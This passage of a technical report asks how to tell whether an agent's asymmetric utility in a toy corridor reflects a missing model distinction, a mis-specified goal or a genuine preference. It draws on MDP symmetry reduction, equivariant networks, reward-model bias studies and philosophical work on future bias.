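Ravindran and Barto mainly wanted to capture symmetries that relabel actions as well as states. In a grid of 25 cells with a single goal in the north-east corner, moving east from a cell is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image across the diagonal through the goal. Dean and Givan's method cannot merge the two cells, because it compares "east" only with "east". Ravindran and Barto use a homomorphism, which maps each state to a state of a smaller process and each action in that state to an action of the smaller process. It must preserve rewards, and the probability of moving from one merged state to another must equal the total probability of the original moves it stands for. An optimal policy for the smaller process then gives one for the original. In the grid example, the 25 cells reduce to 15. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement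 Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that reductions of this kind lower the bounds on how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy.

For diagnosing a utility function the extension goes too far, since it would raise an alarm about the goal in de Blanc's corridor.

The procedure also has practical limits. It needs a complete model, and many models describe their states by variables instead of listing them. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest grouping for such a model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, even when the grouping has a short description. The procedure also compares probabilities exactly, so it separates the states if an agent has estimated one probability as 0.500 and its mirror image as 0.501. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, by Dean et al., allows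 small mismatches within a block. But Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent process is NP-hard even when the states are listed.

### Splitting a state by its history

An agent that learns from experience has no complete model to refine. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) presents an algorithm for such agents when their percepts do not reveal the state. The algorithm splits an internal state of the agent's model only when doing so helps to predict returns.

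The agent begins with one internal state for each percept, acts for a while, and records its returns. For each internal state, it groups the returns by the preceding state and the next action. If the same action yields returns with non-overlapping confidence intervals for two preceding states, the agent makes copies of the internal state and assigns the two preceding states to different copies. It then re-estimates the model and repeats the test. The agent splits a state only when the history predicts a difference in returns, since other fluctuations may be chance.

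The algorithm can end with fewer internal states than there are places. In one M-shaped test maze, three places produce the same percept, but the agent should go south from the centre and north from the two sides. The algorithm ends with two internal states for these places, one for the centre and one for both sides.

Separating states only when they call for different actions merges too many of them. Suppose the agent should turn right at each of two junctions, but the turn yields far more utility at one of them. An agent that merges the junctions will act correctly at both, but when it chooses between the roads leading to them, it will take the slightly shorter road even if that leads to the worse junction.

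Chrisman conjectured that an agent could not make distinctions based on utility. Wierstra and Wiering (2004), in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models*, credit McCallum with refuting the conjecture, but note that his algorithm is slow and looks back only one step. It may never find a sequence of percepts that predicts the return if no single percept does. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, introduced a faster successor that stores its history in a tree. Wierstra and Wiering instead made the model predict returns along with percepts. When they gave returns no weight in one maze, most runs failed to meet their standard within 100 trials. With a modest weight on returns, the agent learned the maze, but McCallum's tree-based algorithm needed only about a quarter as many trials.

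What McCallum's procedure finds in the original corridor, where the agent perceives only "end" or "middle", depends on where the trials start. Suppose the agent uses the rewards to revise its model between trials but not to track its position during them. If every trial starts in cell 1 and lasts a few moves, "middle, reached from an end" usually means cell 2, and "middle, reached from a middle cell" usually means cell 3. The returns differ, so the procedure splits "middle", and in later rounds it can split "end" in the same way. This recovers the distinction between the end where the agent began and the other end. If the trials start at either end equally often, no history of actions and percepts predicts a difference, for the same reason that the asymmetric part of U was irrelevant to choice under a symmetric belief, so the procedure has no grounds for a split, however long it runs.

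A distinction can therefore be missing even when no split occurs. The sleeper at one end of the corridor leaves no trace in the agent's percepts, so no amount of memory would help. Whether a split occurs also depends on the policy the agent followed while collecting returns, since a different policy can produce different returns.

### What a symmetric network cannot learn

A third approach uses an equivariant neural network, which means that transforming the input by a given symmetry transforms the output in the same way. For a network f and a symmetry g, f(gx) = g f(x). Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, prove that the output of an equivariant network is at least as symmetric as its input. The proof is that if g leaves the input x unchanged, then g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x), so g leaves the output unchanged too. The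 physicist Pierre Curie stated a similar principle about nature, that an asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes.

Smidt and colleagues trained one such network to move the corners of a rectangle to the corners of a square, which it learned quickly and accurately. A second network, trained to turn the square into the rectangle, could not learn the task however long it trained. A square looks the same after a quarter-turn, so the input did not determine whether the rectangle should lie along the x axis or the y axis. The network gave equal weight to both possibilities for each corner.

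They then used this failure to find out what was missing. They gave every corner the same additional input, initially zero, and trained the network until it stopped improving. Then they alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the new input, each time using the gradient to reduce the error. The gradient can be less symmetric than the input because the error also depends on the target. A penalty kept the new input sparse.

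The trained input distinguished the x direction from the y direction and kept every symmetry of the rectangle. Its simplest component varies as x² − y², which changes sign under a quarter-turn. The procedure found four such components, because any one of them was sufficient and the gradients did not favour one over the others. Restricting the permitted inputs, or penalising complicated ones, leaves only the simplest. In a harder test on crystals, the same method found that the missing information took the form of rotation axes at certain atoms, one per atom.

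In the corridor, a function that respects reflection can only produce a utility of the form (a, b, b, a), and the closest it can come to (0, 0, 0, 1) in squared error is Ū. If we give the function an extra input with one number for each cell, which it adds directly to its output, reducing the error turns that input into (−½, 0, 0, ½), the asymmetric part of U. This correctly shows that the model needs a variable with opposite values at the two ends and no effect in the middle. It doesn't show that the variable represents a charger or a sleeper, because an invented variable like "desirability" would look the same.

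In *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution*, Wang, Hofgard and colleagues (2024) determine which symmetries fail instead of reconstructing an input. An ordinary group convolution applies one filter in several orientations and weights them equally. The relaxed version gives each orientation its own adjustable weight. These weights start out equal, and Wang and colleagues prove that training breaks only symmetries that the input and the target do not share.

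They tested this on a three-layer network with four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. When the network learned to map a square to a square, the weights stayed equal. When the target was a rectangle, the weights for no turn and a half-turn stayed equal to each other, and so did the weights for the two quarter-turns, but the two pairs differed. When the target had no symmetry, all four weights differed. One could tell from the weights alone that the rectangle is symmetric under a half-turn but not a quarter-turn.

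Both methods require someone to propose the symmetries in advance. They also detect asymmetries in data, which may come from how the data were collected rather than from the utility function. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset may be less symmetric than the full range of cases it comes from. For example, if a robot has spent most of its time at the east end of a corridor, most of its records will come from that end, regardless of what its builder wanted.

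### Comparing two predictors

Chang and colleagues, whose separate measures of reward and transition asymmetry came up earlier, also worked out how much a false assumption of symmetry can cost, and built a detector for the places where it fails. Let R and P be the true rewards and transition probabilities, and R̄ and P̄ their averages over the symmetries. For a state s and an action a, the two discrepancies are

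ε_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(s, a)|,

ε_P(s, a) = ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)|, with the sum over every next state s′.

If no reward exceeds R_max in size, no return can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). One step of planning with the averaged process instead of the true one then introduces an error of at most

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_P(s, a).

Such an error can recur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, and δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). So for any state and first action, the optimal values of the true and averaged processes differ by at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ.

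In the fully observed corridor with γ = 0.9, the transition discrepancy is zero and the largest reward discrepancy is ½, so the bound is ½/0.1 = 5. The actual gap is also 5, because staying in cell 4 is worth 1/0.1 = 10 under U and ½/0.1 = 5 under Ū. The mistake can also affect behaviour. An agent in cell 1 that plans with Ū stays there, even though crossing is worth about 4.6 under U.

The bound is much less informative about transitions. On the sloping floor, "move" goes downhill from a middle cell with probability 0.6, so the transition discrepancy there is 0.1. With utility Ū, values in this corridor lie between 0 and V_max = 5, but the bound is 9, so it rules nothing out. The largest actual gap is about 0.065. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a break in the dynamics matters much to the agent.

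The detector has to work without knowing R and P. It takes a proposed symmetry group and a record of the agent's experience, and trains two predictors of what will happen next, only one of which is constrained to respect the symmetries. The predictors agree where the symmetry holds, since both can learn the correct prediction, but differ where it fails, because the constrained one can learn only an average. The method marks a state and action as symmetry-breaking if the disagreement exceeds the mean by more than κ standard deviations. A further network learns from these labels when the agent should rely on the symmetry.

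The basic version of the detector predicts only the next state, so it would find nothing wrong in the corridor. Testing a utility function would require the reward predictions that Chang and colleagues added for some of their experiments. The threshold also works poorly unless breaks are rare. If the agent tries both actions equally often in all four cells, the predictors should disagree by ½ in half of the cases and by 0 in the rest, so the mean and the standard deviation are both ¼. With κ = 1.5, the setting for the grids with up to 20 obstacles, the threshold is 0.625, and the detector marks nothing. With κ below 1, it marks cells 1 and 4 equally, because each is equally far from the average of the two.

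The main experiments used a 15 × 15 grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 on every other step. The proposed symmetries were the quarter-turns. Fixed obstacles broke them, but the state omitted the obstacles and listed only the positions of the agent and the goal. With no obstacles, over 100,000 steps and five random seeds, the new method matched a learner that always assumed symmetry. As the number of obstacles rose to 40, that learner's performance fell fastest, and the new method's lead over all the other methods grew.

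In another test, half of the obstacles became passable, but the agent received a penalty of 0.5 for crossing one. The new method again earned the highest returns, in layouts with 10 and 30 obstacles. Chang and colleagues say this change breaks symmetry only in the reward, but they also report that the other half still blocked the agent, so the dynamics were not symmetric either. The experiment shows that the method can handle penalties in the reward, but it is weaker evidence about cases like the corridor, where only the reward is asymmetric.

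Results on simulated robots were more mixed. For a robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, learners with strict symmetry became unstable or collapsed, and the new method did best. For a swimming robot with nearly exact symmetry, strict symmetry gave the best final returns. A hopping robot learned fastest with the new method but performed slightly better at the end of training with no symmetry. Chang and colleagues add that the extra predictors take time to train, and that where something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the method makes little use of the symmetry and offers little advantage.

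### From a location to a diagnosis

When the dynamics break a symmetry that the agent's model contains, the model is probably missing a variable that would improve its predictions. In the obstacle example, someone with only the record of the agent's positions could see where the two predictors disagreed, go there, and find a wall. Similarly, a break in the corridor's dynamics could lead a tester to the sloping floor, and refining the model to include the slope is justified whatever the agent wants.

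The agent's goal may still have nothing to do with the slope, because the floor may slope towards cell 4 by coincidence. The tester still has to level the floor and see whether the preference changes.

If only the reward breaks the symmetry, all three readings remain possible. Suppose three designers write U = (0, 0, 0, 1) for the same symmetric corridor. One values cell 4 because it has the highest number, another because someone is asleep there, and the third meant to reward both ends but made a mistake. In all three cases, partition refinement produces the same four blocks, the extra input takes the same form, and the reward discrepancy is ½ at both ends. Better algorithms could not distinguish the cases, because they would receive the same input in each. The cases differ in how the designer arrived at U, so the tester has to investigate that.

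The procedures also take the utility function as given, so they cannot show that a distinction should matter. McCallum's "utile" distinctions help predict whatever rewards the agent receives. If a designer mistakenly assigned utility 1 to cell 3 instead of cell 4, partition refinement would separate all four cells in one round, because "move" leads to cell 3 with probability 0 from cell 1, ½ from cell 2 and 1 from cell 4.

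## The third reading: the utility was specified wrongly

A designer may have wanted the agent to stand at either end of the corridor but assigned a utility of 1 to only one end. This is a specification error, a mismatch between the utility function as written, learned or measured and the goal it should express. The utility then needs to be corrected, and the model needs no new distinction.

The row (0, 0, 0, 1) looks the same whether or not it is a mistake, so we need a standard outside the utility to call it wrong. For an artificial agent, the obvious standard is what its designer intended, while for a person it is more often what they would endorse after reflection. If neither is on record, we can compare the utility with a wider body of choices, such as the designer's instructions for other corridors. Any of these standards can be indefinite, because the designer may never have thought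 about the other end, a person's considered judgement may vary with how they are asked, and a body of choices usually fits more than one goal.

### Errors in writing

Suppose a designer wants the agent in the middle of the corridor, so the intended utility is (0, 1, 1, 0), but swaps the last two entries and writes (0, 1, 0, 1). (The corridor examples in this section were worked out for this report.) The result is not invariant, so the symmetry test detects a problem, but it may not show what the designer intended. Averaging over orbits gives (½, ½, ½, ½), which erases the goal by making the agent indifferent to where it stands. Averaging would have worked for a designer who meant both ends and typed only one, since (½, 0, 0, ½) ranks the cells exactly as (1, 0, 0, 1) does.

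The test also misses any error that leaves the utility invariant. A designer who prefers the end states but writes (0, 1, 1, 0) has reversed the goal, and the test doesn't detect it because that utility is invariant.

### Errors in measurement

Suppose the designer doesn't mind which end the agent stands at, but has to pick one cell on a form. They tick cell 4, and the utility function records a strict preference they never had.

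The wording of a question can distort much weightier preferences. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment in which 152 people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 people read about the same programmes with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently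 under the other wording.

These answers violate the principle that *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) calls invariance, under which a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Two descriptions count as describing the same problem if the decision maker would agree, on reflection, that they do. In a study of treatments for lung cancer, 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics were given as survival rates, and 44 percent did when the same statistics were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

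This kind of invariance is about descriptions, whereas the symmetry condition is about states. "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, so a utility function on outcomes cannot give them different values. But cells 1 and 4 are different places, and preferring one of them is a mistake only if it departs from the goal that somebody actually has.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that framing effects are always irrational. He argues that a frame can draw attention to a real reason for or against an outcome, and that in a complicated case a person may need several frames to see all the reasons. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter or fail his fleet and his people. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter, though he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his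 daughter are the same act. Bermúdez distinguishes this from the laboratory cases, in which people tend to abandon their conflicting preferences once told that the options are equivalent.

Agamemnon is right that both descriptions capture something that matters. But refining the model would not help him, because the sacrifice is both obedient and murderous under either description. Even if the model includes both features, the sacrifice still needs a single utility, and Agamemnon has not settled on one. Anyone who measures his utility under only one description will get a number that he would reject under the other.

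The people whose ratings train language models are subject to the same effects. Developers commonly use human judgements to fit a reward model, which scores responses to prompts, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and judged that in 25 of them the content gave nobody any basis for a stable preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 14 cases, real considerations conflicted. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one day and evasive another.

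In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. For pairs of prompts that said the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers themselves decided which prompts were equivalent, and some pairs are debatable. Still, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. It is hard to see why the second request would deserve 0. Collecting more ratings would not necessarily cancel such errors, since the less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average.

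The preferences a language model states can also depend on the order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options over 10 time horizons, with each pair shown in both orders. For most model families, order had the greatest effect at horizons of one to five years. For some, swapping the options usually changed which one the model chose, which means that position mattered more than content.

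A common precaution is to ask in both orders and combine the answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model compared 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, with 20 repetitions per pair balanced between the two orders, which makes 63,000 questions for each wording. Rewording the questions changed the preferences far less than changing the context did, for example from a news article to a school essay. Balancing the orders is like averaging a utility function over an orbit, and it removes whatever depends on order alone. But a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent between the countries, when it may have no view about them.

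### Errors in learning

An agent that learns its utility from examples may learn to value a feature that only happened to accompany the goal. If every example of good behaviour shows a robot at the east end of the corridor, the agent cannot tell whether the examples are good because the robot is at an end or because it is at the east end.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found a similar accidental pattern in RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score good responses above bad ones. In its mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped only the formats, accuracy could fall from over 95 percent to 73 percent. They applied 28 kinds of change, including typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases, to the inputs of ten leading reward models.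 They looked mainly at whether the ranking of two responses stayed the same, because a clumsier style might justify a lower score for both. Some models did worse than chance, and the classifier that was originally most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the changes. The format swap is safer evidence than the paraphrases, because another language model wrote those and may have altered the meaning of some.

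A strong preference for a feature is not an error if the people concerned share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5 percent of the time. People liked lists too, so reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of these cases, the lowest rate for any feature. Without the human judgements, the preference for lists would have looked like the worst fault. The disagreement was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, and 39.4 percent across all the features and models.

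Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, came closest to the symmetry test. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person mentioned was black or white, or a woman or a man, where the difference should not have affected the answer. Then they had a reward model score the same response under both prompts. It gave the higher score under the white prompt in 69.0 percent of the race comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8 percent of the gender comparisons. The average gap was about 0.24 on the model's own scale in both cases.

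Most of this gap has no effect on training, because the training method compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. A bonus for every response to the white prompt changes none of those comparisons. Similarly, an agent that can't tell which end it is at cannot use a preference for cell 4. The harm comes from a smaller effect, which is that responses gained more under the kind of prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Training therefore rewards the language model for answering the two groups differently. Ordinary training did increase the differences between groups, and the best of the researchers' alternatives slowed the increase but didn't stop it.

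### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The reward model's training could not have ruled out the 0.24 gap. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. These comparisons depend only on differences in score, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt fits the data equally well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises this ambiguity for many kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result.

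Their rewards can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. One change that optimal behaviour never reveals is potential shaping, which adds a term built from any function Φ of the states:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the agent can see its cell, γ is 0.9, and R₁ gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins at an end. Let Φ be 10 at cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Under R₂ the agent gets 9 for entering cell 4, 0 for staying there and −9 for leaving, while a step that begins in cell 1 still gets 1. The rewards at the two ends now differ, but an agent that maximises R₂ behaves the same way as one that maximises R₁. Both move until they reach an end and then stay there. A learner that watches this behaviour could settle on R₂, and somebody who inspected R₂ might start looking for a sleeper.

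Demonstrations from an imperfect agent can reveal more. If a person makes more mistakes between options of nearly equal value, the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. In the models that Skalse and colleagues analyse, noisy comparisons therefore determine the reward more closely than perfect ones. Noisy demonstrations still leave potential shaping undetermined. They also cannot rule out a change that raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another so that the expected reward stays the same, and such a change can do damage later.

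In the level corridor, a move from cell 3 is equally likely to lead to cell 4 or cell 2, so adding 10 to the reward for the step to cell 4 and subtracting 10 from the reward for the step to cell 2 doesn't change the expected reward. In the sloping corridor, the agent goes from cell 3 to cell 4 with probability 0.6, so the same change adds an average of 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2 each time the agent moves from cell 3. With γ = 0.9, resting in cell 4 is worth 10, but moving in and out of it is worth about 11.8, so the agent stops resting there. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward learned in this way can have any expected value.

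A utility function on states alone, like U, does not allow that change, since it cannot assign different values to different results. The data can still leave the utility function ambiguous, however. A demonstrator who always starts in cell 4 and stays there fits (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) equally well, until somebody observes what they do from cell 1. A demonstrator who doesn't know which end is which never reveals a preference between them. Before interpreting a learned asymmetry, it is therefore worth checking whether an invariant utility would fit the same data. If one does, the data neither support the asymmetry nor count against it.

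### When the goal really is asymmetric

To avoid these accidents, a designer may make the utility respect every symmetry of the model. If the goal was to guard a sleeper at cell 4, this is also a specification error, because the two ends then have equal value and the agent may settle at the wrong one. The new utility passes the invariance test, so the test cannot detect this error.

Demir and colleagues tried to guard against the corresponding mistake in language models. They sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into 1,737 that should get the same answer, 379 that should get different answers and 466 for which either would do. Cooking instructions should not depend on the cook's race, but a list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male ones, and some health risks differ between groups. Training on all three kinds of pair but requiring consistency only for the first preserved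 the quality of the answers that should differ, whereas ordinary training lowered it. A language model assigned the labels, following a policy the researchers had developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable views about when a person's race or gender is relevant.

Training a reward model to be invariant can reduce its accuracy, even where invariance seems appropriate. Wu and colleagues trained one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat, altering the inputs then lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points instead of 15.3, but accuracy on the unaltered inputs also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. They suspect that scores on the original test partly reflect overfitting, which could account for some of that drop. Overfitting to the original test can't explain the results on safety questions, where the new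 model was slightly worse on the altered inputs too, at 73.1 percent against 75.3. They attribute this to the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data.

### Tests for a specification error

The most useful evidence is usually the history of the utility function. For a hand-written one, this means the specification, earlier versions of the file and any notes on what the entries were for; for a learned one, it means the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 comparisons from the data behind their reward models and found that when only one of two responses was structured, for example as a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, which seems too small an imbalance to produce such a large disagreement with people. They then added examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost, and retrained. Overall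 disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Changing the data therefore changes the preference, but most of the disagreement remained, and its source may lie elsewhere.

The next step is to repeat the process with the states exchanged. If the robot's records came mostly from the east end, the tester can collect new ones mostly from the west end, keep the designer's instructions the same and train again. If the preference moves to the west end, it came from where the robot spent its time; otherwise it has some other source, such as the designer's goal. The relabelling test, by contrast, changes the cells' numbers but not the robot's experience. With a questionnaire, the tester can list the options in the opposite order or describe the outcomes by lives saved instead of deaths.

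Repeating the training also shows whether the asymmetry has a stable direction. Suppose the tester trains the agent ten times from different random starting points. If it favours cell 4 in about half of the runs and cell 1 in the rest, the training is probably just breaking a tie. If it favours the same cell every time, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten fair coin tosses all agree only once in 512 attempts. The tester should also vary the questions. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), reward models for images ranked pictures of white people higher even when the prompt was a word like "dishonest". If the models had only associated white people with good qualities, the order should have reversed for bad ones.

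A stable direction rules out random error but not systematic error. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The ratings will be perfectly consistent but will measure the wrong thing.

The tester therefore has to ask the person whose goal it is. They can show the designer both ends of the corridor and ask whether the designer would mind if the agent stood at the other one. If the designer wouldn't mind, the utility is wrong and should be (1, 0, 0, 1). If they would, for example because somebody is asleep at cell 4, the model lacks a distinction. If they would mind but can't say why, the preference may be a brute asymmetry. The wording of the question can affect the answer, so the tester should ask it in more than one way and accept "I don't mind" as an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey responses change dramatically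 when people are free to say that they don't know. With a reward model fitted to many people's ratings, there is no single person to ask, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can call the asymmetry an error.

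## Past and future pain as a test case

Most people would rather have pain behind them than ahead of them. This preference is similar to an agent's preference for one end of a corridor, but it is harder to doubt because most people share it. A person is future-biased if, other things being equal, they want pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Philosophers have long argued about what future-biased people are responding to and whether their preference is rational, and their answers resemble the three readings of the agent that wants cell 4.

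### Parfit's patient

The standard case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) quotes at length. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of going to sleep. He has come for a safe but very painful operation. Patients can't have an anaesthetic because they have to cooperate with the surgeon, but afterwards they are given a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. The nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, he hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation, although this would mean ten times as much pain in his life.

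To measure the strength of this preference, let an hour of future pain count as −1 and an hour of past pain as −w. Somebody who doesn't care when a pain occurs has w = 1, and somebody who is indifferent to past pain has w = 0. Parfit's patient prefers −10w to −1, so his w is below 0.1. (This scoring is introduced here, and it assumes that ten hours of pain are ten times as bad as one.)

### Which models contain the symmetry

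The transformation moves an operation from before the patient's waking thoughts to the same distance after them, or the reverse. It keeps the operation's length fixed, so it cannot turn the ten-hour operation into the one-hour one. It also keeps the patient's present evidence fixed, so he wakes in the same bed with the same gap in his memory and no scar. If his utility were invariant under this transformation, ten hours of pain yesterday would be as bad as ten hours tomorrow, and therefore worse than one hour tomorrow. But he hopes that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday, so his utility is not invariant. Averaging his utility over the transformation would give every hour of pain, past or future, the value −(1 + w)/2.

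Whether the transformation is a symmetry depends on the model. Suppose each state is a whole life, described tenselessly (without saying which moment is present), and the description records only how much pain the life contains and how far each pain is from the waking thoughts. It leaves out memory traces and the direction of causation, so nothing in it distinguishes before from after. The transformation is then a symmetry, and yesterday and tomorrow are interchangeable in this model, like the two ends of the corridor.

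In a finite state model of the kind used for the corridor, it is not a symmetry. Let the patient be in state B before the operation, D during it and A afterwards. Time takes B to D, D to A, and A to itself, and the percept is "pain" only in D. The patient cannot tell B from A when he wakes, but swapping them changes the transitions, because only B leads to pain. If D has utility −1 and the other states 0, an agent that adds up utility from now on gets −1 in B and 0 in A. It therefore prefers A, as if w were 0, although its utility function is invariant. An agent that plans in this way is future-biased simply because it counts only what is still to come. (This model, too, is worked out here.)

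### Prior's missing fact

In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), Arthur Prior argued that relief is about more than dates. Suppose you know on Thursday that a headache will end at noon on Friday. The fact that it ends at noon on Friday is the same before and after noon, but you feel relieved only afterwards. On Friday afternoon you are glad that the headache is over, which was not yet true on Thursday. Adding a direction of time to the tenseless model would not capture this, because it was already true on Thursday that the headache would end before your thoughts on Friday afternoon.

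Many philosophers have concluded that tenseless descriptions omit real facts about which events are past, present and future. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, Caruso, Latham and Miller call the corresponding account of future bias the temporal metaphysics explanation. On this account, time really passes, and past pains matter less because they are over. Under this second reading of the asymmetry, the remedy would be to refine the world model so that it marks the present.

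The main difficulty is explaining why the added fact should matter. A model can mark which pains are over without implying that those pains count for less, just as it can mark a cell without making that cell worth reaching. Fernandes (2018), in *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, adds an empirical objection. If people valued future events more because the future is open, they should do so for strangers as much as for themselves, since the future is equally open for everyone. She cited evidence that they did so only for themselves, but that evidence has since become much weaker.

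### The case for neutrality

Temporal neutralists give the first kind of answer. They hold that it is arbitrary to care whether a pain is past or future, much as it is arbitrary to care about a cell's number. Their argument extends an older one against near bias, the preference for pleasures to come sooner and pains later. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls argued that we have no reason to care more about our wellbeing at one time than at another just because that time is closer to the present. The survey *Bias Towards the Future* notes that if this argument works against near bias, it seems to work equally well against future bias. *Against Time Bias* (Greene and Sullivan 2015) concludes that anyone who rejects near bias should accept complete temporal neutrality.

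A defender of future bias can reply that two future pains differ only in how long the person must wait for them, while nobody will have to go through a past pain. But this reply is hard to turn into a justification that doesn't just restate the preference. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it "surprisingly challenging" to justify common attitudes to time.

Tom Dougherty's argument concerns the preference's consequences. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shows that somebody who is both future-biased and averse to risk will take a series of pills that leaves them with more pain and better off in no respect. The following version uses figures chosen here:

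1. A coin toss determines a patient's treatment. Heads means 240 minutes of pain on Tuesday and 60 on Thursday, while tails means none on Tuesday and 180 on Thursday. The patient doesn't learn the result, and a drug removes all memory of Tuesday.
2. On Monday, heads is the worse prospect, with 300 minutes of pain against 180. To make the worst case less bad, the patient takes a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes after heads but lengthens it by 30 after tails.
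3. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer counts. Tails is now the worse prospect, with 210 minutes still to come against 31, so the patient takes a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes after tails but lengthens it by 30 after heads.
4. In total, the patient suffers 301 minutes after heads instead of 300, or 181 after tails instead of 180.

A neutral patient would refuse the second pill, because heads would still be the worse result. The scheme also works on a patient whose future bias is only partial. With these figures, a patient who always tries to improve the worst case will take both pills if w is below about 0.62.

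The scheme works on some real people. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller 2023), cited by Caruso, Latham and Miller, reports an experiment in which about 25 percent of people had both attitudes and made choices that left them worse off. The argument shows that having both attitudes can leave a person worse off, but not which one to give up. Dougherty presented it as a puzzle because each attitude seems permissible on its own. The argument also doesn't show that future bias is arbitrary, since someone with an excellent reason to discount past pain would end up worse off by the same minute.

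### Do people feel the same about others?

Neutralists also argue that future bias is suspiciously selective, because it seems to disappear when the pain is someone else's. In another of Parfit's cases, an exile learns that his dying mother faces months of severe pain. The next day he hears that the timing was wrong, and that she has already suffered and died. Parfit reports that this correction would not comfort him. But Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton point out in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* (2021) that if the suffering is in the past, the mother has also had a shorter life, which is a reason to prefer the first report regardless of time bias.

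For years the main experimental support came from *A Wrinkle in Time* (Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, 2008). The researchers asked people how much they should be paid for five hours of data entry. By Fernandes's account, the average was $125.04 if the work was a month in the future and $62.20 if it was a month in the past. In a study that compared people's own work with a stranger's, participants asked for 60 percent more for their own work if it was in the future than if it was in the past, but recommended the same pay for the stranger either way. The difference appeared only when separate groups each considered one version. It disappeared when the same people answered both, and the researchers suggested that the participants themselves considered it irrational.

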